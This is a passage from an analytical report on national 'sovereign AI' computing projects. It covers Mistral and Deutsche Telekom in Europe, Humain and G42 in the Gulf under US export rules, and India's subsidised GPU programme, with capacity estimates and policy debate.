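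The first cluster was planned before Nvidia's announcement. In March 2025 Fluidstack (2025), a cloud company then based in London, said it would build Mistral a supercomputer at Bruyères-le-Châtel, about 40 kilometres south of Paris, in a data centre provided by the French company Eclairion. insideHPC's *Fluidstack and Eclairion to Deliver 18K GPU Supercomputer in France* (2025) gave the planned size as 18,000 GPUs and 40 megawatts, with delivery that year. Nvidia announced the same number of GPUs in June, so its French announcement seems to have been mostly about a new commercial use for a machine that Mistral already had on order.

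The machine arrived slightly late. VentureBeat reported in May 2026 that the machine had been training Mistral's models since early that year. Timothée Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, said that reaching full speed had required fixing individual compute trays and optical fibres.

In March 2026, Mistral borrowed $830 million to buy 13,800 GB300s, an improved type of Blackwell GPU, which would bring the capacity at Bruyères-le-Châtel to 44 megawatts (Laurent, 2026). The seven lenders included Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank. Invezz (2026) expected the site to open in the second quarter. According to Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral on the loan, Mistral will make some of the capacity available to Nvidia. Nvidia is therefore both a customer of the site and its chip supplier, which is similar to its position with other cloud companies whose income it guarantees.

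It is unclear how many GPUs are running there. In June 2026 NVIDIA wrote that Mistral's first deployment was operational with 18,000 "GB200 systems". Each GB200 contains two GPUs, which would make 36,000, but an earlier NVIDIA post described the first phase as 18,000 Blackwell and Blackwell Ultra *GPUs*, which matches the March 2025 plan. The GB300 is a Blackwell Ultra product, so the 13,800 in the loan could be part of the 18,000 or additional to them. If they were additional, 31,800 GPUs would share 44 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each. A GB300 can draw about that much without the rest of the server. The original plan allowed 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, and at that rate the site has enough power for just under 20,000. The orders therefore probably overlap, or some of the machines are elsewhere. Mistral did not say in March how it would install the GB300s or what share of the 44 megawatts they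 would use.

Mistral has also announced a 10-megawatt centre at Les Ulis, near Paris, which was due to open in the third quarter of 2026 and will run models but not train them. Another, at Borlänge in Sweden, will take until 2027. European Business Magazine's *Mistral Raises $830M for Nvidia-Powered AI Centres* gives the company's target as 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027. Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026) gives a higher target of as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030. The company is also working with Bpifrance, Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX on Campus AI, a network of French data centres whose main site would have a capacity of 1.4 gigawatts.

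Mistral is pre-selling this capacity. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, describes the "European Compute Unit", a commitment of about five years with no early exit that customers can spend on Mistral's computing once it exists. The first five buyers are the chip-equipment maker ASML, the travel-technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. Such contracts help Mistral borrow, but they are imperfect evidence of demand. ASML had led Mistral's previous funding round, as Stanciuc points out, so it was partly backing its own investment.

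In September 2026 Mistral raised another €3 billion. Samsung led the round alongside the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and the investment firm PSG Equity, and Euronews (2026) reported that much of the money would go into data centres. At Huang's August estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt, €3 billion pays for less than 60 megawatts, so Mistral will need lenders and large customers for nearly all the rest of a gigawatt.

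One of those customers is Microsoft, which agreed in July 2026 to spend billions of dollars on Mistral's European computing. La Clé Publique's *Mistral lève 3 milliards pour sa capacité de calcul européenne* (2026) presents the deal as a sign that Mistral now sells an asset few model developers own, but notes that the critical chips still come from an American supplier. Microsoft is also American, and any capacity it takes is unavailable to European developers unless Microsoft rents it back to them.

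Mistral's finance chief, Bergqvist, made the opposite case after a decision to limit foreign access to two advanced models from the American company Anthropic. Euronext quotes Bergqvist as saying that politics affects access to AI and that Europe needs its own provider. This is a good argument for a European model developer with its own machines, because Washington could cut off a rented American model overnight, while GPUs already installed in France would keep working. Washington could still block the next shipment of GPUs, which matters a great deal to a company that plans to grow more than twentyfold by 2030.

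### Deutsche Telekom's industrial AI cloud

The Munich project was designed to let manufacturers simulate factories and products, train robots and run AI models. NVIDIA (2025) said that Nvidia was "building" it, but Deutsche Telekom's statement, *AI Turbo for Gigafactories*, is clearer about the division of labour. According to Langkamp, Nvidia would supply the chips and other hardware, while Telekom would be responsible for the data centre, operations, sales and security.

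Telekom installed two types of Nvidia machine: DGX B200 servers, for training and running large models, and RTX PRO servers, which are better suited to graphics and simulation. When the two companies presented the project in November 2025, they described it as a €1 billion partnership but did not say how the cost was split. In *For a sovereign Germany* (Schindera), Telekom called the project a "purely private-sector initiative", although the German state is a major shareholder in Telekom.

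Telekom's Munich AI factory opened on schedule in February 2026. Telekom and its partner Polarise had gutted a bank's old data centre in the Tucherpark district and refitted it in about six months, using water from a nearby stream for cooling. Kühn reports in *Germany's first AI factory for industry officially goes into operation in Munich* that the site has nearly 10,000 GPUs and that customers were already using over a third of the capacity. Telekom had said beforehand that the site would add around 50% to the computing power available for AI in Germany. If so, Europe's largest economy previously had the equivalent of only about 20,000 such GPUs. This is the best evidence for the supporters' view that Europe badly lacked local capacity.

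By November the customers included Siemens, Daimler Truck, the robotics companies Agile Robots and Wandelbots, and the legal AI company Noxtua. Seven research institutions and two start-ups are also developing SOOFI, an open language model of about 100 billion parameters for European languages, and training it at the site. Leibniz University Hannover awarded Telekom that contract after an international tender. The contract, which is for renting hardware rather than buying it, is the clearest case in Munich of a public body paying for the service.

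Reports differ slightly on how full the site is. *Deutsche Telekom-Aktie* (2026) put use at just over 60% in September. Rhein-Zeitung's *Telekom verdoppelt KI-Rechenleistung in München* (2026) reported in November that the site had been full soon after it opened, and Ferri Abolhassan, the head of Telekom's T-Systems division, said "we are sold out". Both reports would be true if customers had reserved capacity they were not yet using, which may have been the case. Either way, demand was strong enough for Telekom to announce an expansion costing just under €250 million, according to Bernhard's *Ausverkauft*.

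Telekom says the expansion will double the number of high-performance chips and raise the site's power to 20 megawatts. It probably won't add another 10,000 GPUs, since €250 million would buy fewer than 5,000 at about €52,000 each, the amount Mistral borrowed per GB300. Telekom is adding B300s, the newer version of the B200, so the doubling may refer only to the more powerful of its two types of chip. Abolhassan said customers mainly wanted the more powerful chips, while the others were harder to sell and needed more explaining. Telekom did not give an exact number or a delivery date.

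Telekom calls the cloud sovereign because a German company runs it in Germany under European data rules. Antonio Krüger, who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, said at the opening that being able to rely on a European provider strengthens technological sovereignty. That is true of the data and the service contract, but customers still use Nvidia's chips and software, including the CUDA-X libraries and the Omniverse simulation platform. A manufacturer that builds its factory simulations on Omniverse can move them fairly easily to another data centre with Nvidia machines, but would have to redo much of the work to use a competitor's chips. The German digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, defended the arrangement by saying that Germany could develop its own skills only through open partnerships, not isolation. This policy is reasonable, but it accepts the dependence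 that critics complain about.

### The agreements with model builders

In another release that day, *NVIDIA Partners With Europe Model Builders and Cloud Providers to Accelerate Region's Leap Into AI*, NVIDIA (2025) named twelve partners that would use its Nemotron methods to improve their national models. They included the Barcelona Supercomputing Center in Spain, Bielik.AI in Poland, Domyn in Italy, H Company and LightOn in France, the University of Ljubljana in Slovenia, and Sweden's national library with the country's academic supercomputing body. One partner was a government, the Slovak Republic. Dicta in Israel and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates were the two partners outside Europe.

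The partners already had models, so the main purpose was to make them cheaper to run and better at business tasks. Nvidia would search automatically for a more efficient design, distil the partner's model into it, and train the result further with reinforcement learning and synthetic data. This work would run on Nebius, Nscale and Fluidstack GPUs in Europe, which customers would rent through Nvidia's marketplace, DGX Cloud Lepton. Companies could use the finished models through Perplexity, an American AI search service, or as NIM microservices, Nvidia's ready-to-run packages.

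Nvidia did not say in the release who would own the adapted weights. It called the models the partners' "open LLMs", which suggests that each partner would keep its model and publish the new version itself. If the partner publishes the weights, formal ownership matters less, because nobody needs Nvidia's packaging to run them. The licence still matters, particularly for commercial use, as do any conditions on Nvidia's synthetic data. A government that funds such a model should settle these points in its own contract, because Nvidia's announcement leaves them open and states in the small print that its product descriptions are not "a commitment, promise, or legal obligation".

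In a blog post accompanying the Paris announcements, NVIDIA listed Barcelona, Bielik.AI and UTTER, a European research consortium, among the groups contributing specialised models as NIM microservices. NVIDIA expected the first distilled models before the end of 2025. Its June 2026 review of progress in France covers several French models but not the promised Perplexity service.

That review describes two different kinds of national model. The French software company LINAGORA used Nemotron and NeMo software to build Luciole, a family of models with up to 23 billion parameters, and released both the models and their training data. It pretrained them from scratch on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer that France already had, so Luciole did not need a new AI factory. Luciole's developers control what the models learned and could reproduce them without Nvidia's weights. H Company builds its Holotron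 agents on Nvidia's own Nemotron models. It can change its copy of Nemotron but relies on Nvidia for the next generation of the base model.

### What the governments committed

Nvidia's main release included statements from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, the British technology secretary, Peter Kyle, and the Italian industry minister, Adolfo Urso. All three praised the projects, but none said how much public money would be spent or how many GPUs the state would buy. The table separates the private projects from what public bodies have done.

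| Country | Main project in June 2025 | Endorsement | What public bodies have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Mistral, 18,000 GPUs | President | Bpifrance joined the loan; Caisse des Dépôts reserved future capacity |
| Germany | Deutsche Telekom, 10,000 GPUs | Digital and research ministers, in November 2025 | A university rents capacity for SOOFI |
| Italy | Domyn, number not given | Industry minister | The CINECA supercomputing consortium planned a new AI factory |
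| Spain | Telefónica, hundreds of GPUs | None in the release | The Barcelona Supercomputing Center planned a new AI factory |
| United Kingdom | Nebius and Nscale, 14,000 GPUs | Technology secretary | No purchase announced |

France has gone furthest in backing its project with public money. As a lender and a customer, it shares some of the risk without owning the machines. Mistral also provides AI services to the French armed forces. The Italian case is the least clear. Nvidia said it was working with "Domyn and the government", and Urso spoke of an agreement, but neither described anything the state would pay for. Kyle's statement was mostly about Nvidia's British technology centre, which he hoped would help the government's "AI Growth Zones", areas set aside for data centres. The 14,000 British GPUs were the first phase of two companies' investment plans and should be counted as announced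 capacity, separately from the capacity operating in France and Germany.

European public institutions that buy Nvidia hardware mostly buy supercomputers for research. In June 2026, NVIDIA (2026) counted 35 systems in development across Europe for national supercomputing centres, AI factories and universities. These systems get much less attention than Mistral or Telekom, but they fit the term "government deal" better.

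### The EU gigafactories

The European Union also wants to support much larger AI data centres, which it calls gigafactories. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven of them for about €30 billion, according to the news agency Xinhua. That is a little over €4 billion each, which at Huang's figure of $60 billion per gigawatt would pay for about 80 megawatts, far less than a gigawatt. Each gigafactory would still have almost twice the capacity of Mistral's site at Bruyères-le-Châtel and four times that of the Munich site after its expansion.

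Nvidia has been preparing for the AI gigafactory market since the Paris conference, where it described the Munich cloud as a "launchpad" for manufacturers "in anticipation of" the gigafactories. So far it is a likely supplier and an adviser to potential bidders. By June 2026, eight French companies had jointly bid to host a gigafactory, and Nvidia was developing blueprints for gigawatt-scale sites with the French equipment maker Schneider Electric. Bull and Foxconn had announced that they would produce Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems in Europe, with manufacturing in the Czech Republic and final assembly in Angers. European assembly could bring jobs and shorten delivery times, but the systems would still use Nvidia's chips.

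Deutsche Telekom, the most obvious German candidate, has doubts about the terms. Its chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that operators would have to reserve 60% of a gigafactory's capacity for the public sector. He expected the tender to produce utilisation of at most 10 to 15% across the whole facility, not just the computing equipment. He said investors could not currently finance the idle machines. Höttges was negotiating in public, so his numbers may be pessimistic. But they fit Telekom's experience in Munich, where Abolhassan said that money, land and even electricity were available and that the real work was finding customers.

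Höttges still wants a gigafactory in Bavaria, possibly of hundreds of megawatts, but Telekom had made no investment decision by November. He said that Germany absolutely needed at least one gigafactory, and that Telekom didn't need one but would like to build one if it could make money doing so.

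## The Gulf: Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates

In May 2025, while President Donald Trump was touring the Gulf, Saudi Arabia announced 500 megawatts of AI data centres and the United Arab Emirates announced 5 gigawatts. The Emirati figure is 250 times the 20 megawatts that Deutsche Telekom's Munich site will draw after its expansion. Both Gulf countries have since won American approval to buy tens of thousands of Nvidia's best chips. But by December 2026 there was little public evidence of how many had arrived, and American companies were due to use much of the capacity.

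### Two state-controlled companies

Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, launched Humain that same month as the kingdom's national champion. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both. The state oil company Aramco now holds 49% of Humain, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). Humain builds data centres, rents out computing and develops an Arabic language model.

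G42, based in Abu Dhabi, was founded in 2018. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the Emirates' national security adviser and the president's brother, controls it, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried in The Straits Times. Microsoft bought a minority stake for $1.5 billion in 2024. G42's subsidiary Core42 sells cloud services.

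The Gulf's attractions are energy and state capital. Entarabi quoted Huang as saying in Riyadh in May 2025 that Saudi Arabia was "rich in energy" and was turning that energy into AI supercomputers. Mistral and Telekom had to persuade lenders or shareholders that they would find customers, whereas in Saudi Arabia one arm of the state can lend to another. In November 2026, the National Infrastructure Fund agreed to lend Humain up to $293 million for GPUs drawing about 25 megawatts, and up to $373 million for substations and power lines that could later serve a gigawatt.

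The GPU loan probably covers less than half the price of the chips. Mistral borrowed about $60,000 for each GB300. At that rate, the roughly 11,000 GB300s that 25 megawatts could run would cost more than $600 million. Al-Eqtisadiah (2026), a Saudi newspaper, reported in September that Humain also planned to raise an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors.

Energy supply is also limited. Zanon (2026) points out in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* that, at full capacity, the Emirati campus could use power equal to a quarter of the country's current demand. At Huang's estimate of $60 billion per gigawatt, the campus would cost $300 billion.

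### Humain's plans and its chips

NVIDIA (2025) announced in May 2025 that Humain would build up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, with "several hundred thousand" GPUs. The first phase would be a supercomputer with 18,000 GB300s. Separately, the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, would install up to 5,000 Blackwell GPUs in a "sovereign AI factory".

Humain's plans grew quickly. In November 2025 it announced that it would deploy up to 600,000 Nvidia GPUs within three years, some of them in the United States, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN to deploy 600,000 NVIDIA GPUs across KSA, USA*. By September 2026 it was planning a 6-gigawatt campus and had chosen a contractor for the basic infrastructure, according to MEED's *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure* (2026). MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) reported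 that a much smaller 100-megawatt site in Riyadh was still out to tender in October.

The American approvals were far smaller than these plans. On 19 November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed Humain and G42 each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s (Pietsch, *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, 2025). A gigawatt of computing capacity takes roughly 500,000 such chips, according to the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026), so each approval was enough for about 70 megawatts.

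Humain's most detailed plan so far came in October 2026, when it said it would add up to 84 megawatts, or about 27,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) gives the breakdown:

| Chips | Number | Power | User | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HGX B300 (Blackwell Ultra) | about 6,000 | 14 MW | Not stated | From the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Vera Rubin | about 15,000 | 50 MW | An unnamed American customer | June 2027 |
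| Vera Rubin | about 6,000 | 20 MW | Humain Cloud | July or August 2027 |

The split of the 21,000 Rubin GPUs between the two users is estimated from their shares of the power. Both Rubin projects still depended on final agreements.

Humain did not say whether the 84 megawatts count towards its earlier targets. If the 27,000 GPUs are in addition to the 18,000 from May 2025, the total of 45,000 exceeds the known approval, which is measured in GB300s, a less powerful chip than the Rubin GPU. Humain may have merged the old project into the new one, or it may need another licence. The American customer could also obtain its own licence.

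The clearest report of working hardware is about chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival. In September 2026 AMD, Humain and the network company Cisco announced that AMD's MI355X GPUs were serving customers in Saudi Arabia. They plan to add up to 250 megawatts from 2027 and as much as 1 gigawatt by 2030, according to Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026). Humain can therefore use the competition between two chip suppliers to seek better terms, though both suppliers need permission from the US government.

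### The Abu Dhabi campus

The Emirati plan centres on a single campus of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres) in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) said that G42 would build the campus, that several American companies would help operate it, and that it would run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 kilometres of the site, close enough for cloud services to respond quickly.

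The first gigawatt is called Stargate UAE. G42 (2025) said it was building the cluster for OpenAI, in partnership with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank. Reuters put the cost at $30 billion. That is half of Huang's estimate for a gigawatt, so the figure may be out of date or leave out some of the computing equipment.

G42 planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026. At the Middle East Institute's ratio, that capacity would take about 100,000 GB300s, almost three times what the company was allowed to buy in November 2025. In late October 2026, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still said the opening was expected that year.

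War has since changed the plan. The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February 2026, and Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March these attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April Iran's armed forces published a video that included a map and named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops.

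Six people familiar with the project told Reuters in September that officials were revising it. The first phase would probably stay where it is, with added protection from air attack, while the other 4 gigawatts would be spread around the country. Officials were considering building halls underground and putting the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not determine how much the changes would affect cost or timing, but several hardened sites will almost certainly cost more than one open campus.

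| Stage | Humain | G42 |
|---|---|---|
| Announced, May 2025 | Up to 500 MW; first 18,000 GB300s | 5 GW; first cluster 1 GW |
| Licensed, November 2025 | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, about 70 MW | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent, about 70 MW |
| Licence waived, July 2026 | Not covered | Until 6 April 2027 |
| Scheduled, as of October 2026 | 14 MW from late 2026; 70 MW in mid-2027 | 200 MW by the end of 2026 |
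| Reported in operation | AMD systems | None on the new campus |

Neither company seems to have published how many licensed Nvidia chips it has received. Microsoft has done so for its own Emirati data centres, saying in November 2025 that it had built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s.

### Who gets to use it

The Commerce Department said in May 2025 that the campus's computing resources were "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved cloud service providers". Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies. Neither government published the agreement, but the public statements are consistent with the reported terms.

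Even G42's own fifth may not be for Emirati use. When it received its licence, G42 said the approval would speed up projects including Stargate UAE, whose main tenant is OpenAI. The country still expects to benefit as a customer. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, said the finished cluster could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the world's most advanced models. Those models would be American, running on machines in Abu Dhabi, an arrangement OpenAI treats as part of its own offer to governments.

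The state has more direct control over its ministries' own purchases. Since July 2026, Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, have been able to import advanced AI chips without a licence, but they have not announced any large purchase.

In Saudi Arabia, Humain owns the machines and chooses the tenants, but it too is building largely for Americans. The unnamed customer, first reported in The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026), would get 60% of the October expansion. In November 2025, Elon Musk's xAI also announced a 500-megawatt data centre with Humain, as large as Humain's entire original programme with Nvidia. The capacity most clearly meant for the Saudi state is SDAIA's 5,000 GPUs, or about 10 megawatts. The 20 megawatts for Humain Cloud will also serve businesses and developers.

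The Gulf programme is closer to an export industry than to Nvidia's picture of a country producing its own intelligence, because the hosts use their electricity, land and financing to sell computing. Renting 50 megawatts to an American company does not help develop an Arabic model, though it may be good business and gives the hosts some influence over their tenants.

### What Washington asked for in return

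The US government published some of its conditions and left others to confidential agreements:

| Subject | Condition | How it is known |
|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 35,000 GB300s or equivalent for each company; no numerical cap for approved Emirati buyers since July 2026 | Public statement and rule |
| Security and reporting | "Rigorous" requirements, monitored by BIS | Mentioned in a public statement, without the details |
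| Operators and users | American companies help run the Emirati campus; both governments tighten checks on customers | Press release, without the detailed procedures |
| China | The Emirates cut ties with China in AI | Reuters |
| Investment | The Emirates put money into Stargate's data centres in the United States | Reuters; the Emirati ambassador confirmed investment in American data centres in general |
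| Nationality | G42 and Core42 become US companies by 6 April 2027 or apply again | Public rule |

The November 2025 approvals have the least public documentation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's four-paragraph *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* says that BIS was still "engaging with the companies" about the security and reporting requirements, so Washington announced the approvals before it had finished settling how the companies would comply. The Middle East Institute, which supports the sales, asked the department to publish the requirements so that chipmakers and data-centre operators could plan for them. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (2025) presents the Emirates' American investments as part of a long-term strategy but does not say they were made in exchange for the chips.

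The July 2026 rule is much more specific. Under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), advanced chips can go to the Emirates without a licence if the recipient and every end user belong to one of these groups:

- Emirati government agencies, but not state-owned companies or government contractors
- G42 and Core42
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries

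Everyone else still needs a licence or a place on the list. The Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide on each request to join, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule keeps the general American bans on certain end users and end uses. BIS justified the change by citing the countries' military ties, including the Emirates' help during the war with Iran, and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) call the change a "meaningful liberalization" in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*.

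G42's approval expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts, and G42 and Core42 must apply again if they have not become "U.S. companies" by then. The rule does not define the phrase, which could mean anything from registering a parent company in Delaware to selling a controlling stake. Either way, the Emirates' national champion would come more directly under American law. Washington has thus attached a condition that conflicts with the ordinary meaning of sovereignty to one of the largest projects in Nvidia's sovereign-AI programme.

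The rule does nothing for Humain. Saudi Arabia's conditions are also less well known, beyond the 35,000 limit and the unpublished security requirements.

### The Arabic models: ALLaM, Falcon and Jais

Saudi and Emirati teams built their best-known models before the United States approved any of these chips, and Nvidia's role in those models ranged from substantial to none.

SDAIA introduced the Saudi model ALLaM in 2024. Its developers made some versions by adding Arabic tokens to the vocabulary of Meta's Llama 2 and continuing to train it on a mix of Arabic and English. They trained a 7-billion-parameter version from scratch, first on 4 trillion tokens of English and then on 1.2 trillion of mixed Arabic and English. They used Nvidia's GPUs and its open-source training software, Megatron-LM. Humain has since taken over ALLaM and uses it in its chat app.

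Falcon comes from the Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government. The institute trained the early versions mainly on English web pages, and in 2023 it released one with 180 billion parameters, then among the largest open-weight models in the world. It trained that model on up to 4,096 Nvidia A100s rented from Amazon's cloud. In May 2025 it released an Arabic version, made by giving a 7-billion-parameter Falcon a larger vocabulary and continuing its pretraining. Falcon was already well known when Nvidia began to help directly a month later, by including the institute in the group of model builders it announced in Paris.

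G42's subsidiary Inception developed the 2023 language model Jais with Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and Cerebras, an American company that makes a chip the size of a dinner plate. They trained the first version, which has 13 billion parameters, on a Cerebras supercomputer in the United States rather than on Nvidia hardware. Of its 395 billion training tokens, 116 billion were Arabic. Some later versions were adapted from Llama 2.

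Arabic-language AI therefore cannot be the main reason for building gigawatts of computing in the Gulf. The largest of these projects used rented machines, and 35,000 GB300s are more than eight times as many GPUs as Falcon needed, and each GB300 is far faster than the GPUs Falcon used. A shortage of good Arabic text would limit improvements to ALLaM sooner than a shortage of chips would. The larger sites can only be justified by renting them out, running AI for the whole region, or training a much more ambitious general model, which neither Humain nor G42 has yet done.

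G42 may be moving in that direction. In July 2026 it joined the Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia started. G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said that "frontier open models are essential" (Combs, 2026, *UAE's G42 joins Open Secure AI Alliance started by Nvidia*).

### The dispute over the sales

Supporters think the sales tie the Gulf to American technology when it could have chosen China's. Mohammed Soliman, who wrote the Middle East Institute's memo, argues that the sales keep the region "anchored to the American technology stack" and give American companies a base for selling to Asia and Africa. He also thinks the United States needs computing capacity abroad to stay ahead of China.

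Decent evidence supports the first claim. G42 once worked closely with Chinese companies, and the Emirates gave up a real alternative when they agreed to cut those ties. The dependence should also last, because data centres need new chips every few years. As with Mistral, though, Washington has leverage only over future shipments, not over machines already installed.

Critics worry first about diversion to China. In 2024 the chairman of the US House of Representatives' committee on China asked the Commerce Department to investigate G42's links with Chinese companies. G42 denied having any. Physical smuggling is probably the smaller risk at these sites, because the machines come in heavy, liquid-cooled racks that an inspector can count, and BIS keeps an export control officer in the Emirates. Remote use is harder to detect, since a Chinese developer could rent GPUs through a front company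 without any chips leaving the building. The customer checks matter most for preventing this, but neither government has published them.

Senator Elizabeth Warren has attacked the July rule on national security and corruption grounds. In it, BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, Mistral's state-backed Abu Dhabi partner in Campus AI. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the Trump family. According to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), Warren wants Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify. The payment does not prove that MGX bought the favour, but BIS should have explained why it singled out one company.

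The other worry is the host governments themselves. Both countries are monarchies without an elected parliament that could hold the ruler to account, and in the Emirates the man in charge of national security also controls the main AI company. The July rule lets the Emirati armed forces buy advanced chips without a licence or a numerical limit, and sets no specific conditions on domestic surveillance. Refusing the sales would not have prevented surveillance, which needs far less computing than these sites will have. But the chips could let the governments train or run very capable models outside any American company's supervision. That risk is modest while OpenAI and other American tenants hold most of the capacity, but it would grow if the governments bought large numbers of chips for themselves.

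Supporters also have to account for the risk of Iranian attack. In a January 2026 memo, Soliman recommended the Gulf as a "secure, US government-approved environment" for American AI companies. Two months later Iranian weapons hit Amazon's data centres, and in September Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted.

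## India and Japan: local partners and local-language models

Much of the Gulf's new capacity will serve American tenants, whereas public money in India and Japan goes mainly to domestic model developers. India's government subsidises the hourly rent of GPUs that private companies own, while Japan's has mostly helped companies buy the machines. Developers in both countries have trained large models from scratch on Nvidia hardware, so the two countries come closer than most to doing what Huang tells governments to do.

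### Reliance, Tata, Yotta and L&T

Nvidia announced partnerships with two of India's largest business groups, Reliance and Tata, in September 2023. In October 2024, Huang and Reliance's chairman, Mukesh Ambani, said on stage in Mumbai that a major new Reliance data centre would use Blackwell chips, as Fortune (2024) reported. Nvidia also extended its work with Tata. Both groups have since become suppliers to the government's programme, the IndiaAI Mission. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) lists Reliance's Jio Platforms and Tata Communications among 14 companies with winning bids to provide GPUs. The bids are commitments to supply GPUs and do not show how many either group has running.

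Yotta Data Services, a much smaller company backed by the Hiranandani property group, has made the biggest announcements. In February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, Yotta (2026) said it would install 20,736 Blackwell Ultra GPUs for more than $2 billion and switch them on by August. Nvidia signed a four-year agreement worth over $1 billion to run part of its DGX Cloud service on these GPUs, presumably as a paying tenant. If so, Nvidia is both supplier and customer, as it is at Mistral's French site, and its payments would equal about half the project's cost. Yotta also promised more than 10,000 of the GPUs to the IndiaAI Mission, according to iTnews Asia's *Yotta to build US$2 billion AI hub in India with Nvidia chips*.

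Yotta does not seem to have announced that the cluster opened on time. By late August, its chief executive, Sunil Gupta, was discussing a far larger purchase, saying in Business Standard's *Yotta to order 50K Nvidia Vera Rubin GPUs* (2026) that Yotta was "in the process of ordering" 50,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, for about $7.5 billion, and 45,000 GB300s. He expected deliveries between about March and June 2027, to a 120-megawatt data centre in Delhi that would go live between May and August.

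That building looks too small for Yotta's order. Humain's plans in Saudi Arabia allow about 3.3 kilowatts for each Rubin GPU and 2 kilowatts for each GB300. At those rates the order would need more than 250 megawatts, so Yotta must either spread the chips over several sites or buy fewer. The same article mentions a smaller but binding order for 9,000 Rubin GPUs from AMI Intelligence, part of the energy group Greenko, for a site in Hyderabad.

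Larsen & Toubro (L&T), an engineering and construction group, is the other main partner. Nvidia describes L&T's plans as "gigawatt-scale". Puri's *India Fuels Its AI Mission With NVIDIA*, published at the time of the summit, lists the first steps as an expansion to 30 megawatts in Chennai and a new 40-megawatt site in Mumbai. The cloud company E2E Networks was then putting a cluster of Blackwell B200s in the Chennai centre. In November 2026, L&T's subsidiary Vyoma.AI won a multi-year contract to install additional B300s there, according to India Blooms' *L&T makes big AI push!* (2026). This contract is better evidence of demand than a gigawatt target because a customer wants more GPUs at the same site.

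### Subsidised GPU time from the IndiaAI Mission

The IndiaAI Mission has a budget of ₹103.7 billion, a little over $1 billion. Companies bid to supply GPUs at an hourly price, and approved start-ups and researchers rent them at a 40% discount. India's information technology ministry does not use the budget to buy GPUs itself. In the first round, ten companies offered 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, so at least three-quarters were made by Nvidia.

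On the second day of the summit, the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, put the total at 38,000 GPUs and promised 20,000 more "in the coming weeks", according to PIB's *India's AI Moment* (2026), a government publication. The 38,000 figure covers chips from several makers that approved suppliers have agreed to provide. It doesn't show how many are in use.

Winning bids were low, averaging about ₹115 per GPU-hour over the first three rounds and about ₹140 (roughly $1.50) for an H100. If the discount applies to the winning bid, an Indian start-up can rent an H100 for less than $1 an hour.

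Even so, demand has been weak. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and given them 9.3 million GPU-hours, enough to run 38,000 GPUs for about ten days, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). The total may leave out the largest allocations, which went to developers of foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on). But a senior official told Business Standard in October that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

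In response, the ministry plans to encourage suppliers to sell GPU time abroad at commercial rates. In its latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it will also buy five years of GPU time itself from the winning bidders and allocate it as people apply. At the average price of the earlier rounds, that would cost about ₹50 billion, almost half of the Mission's total budget, and the government would pay whether or not anyone used the machines.

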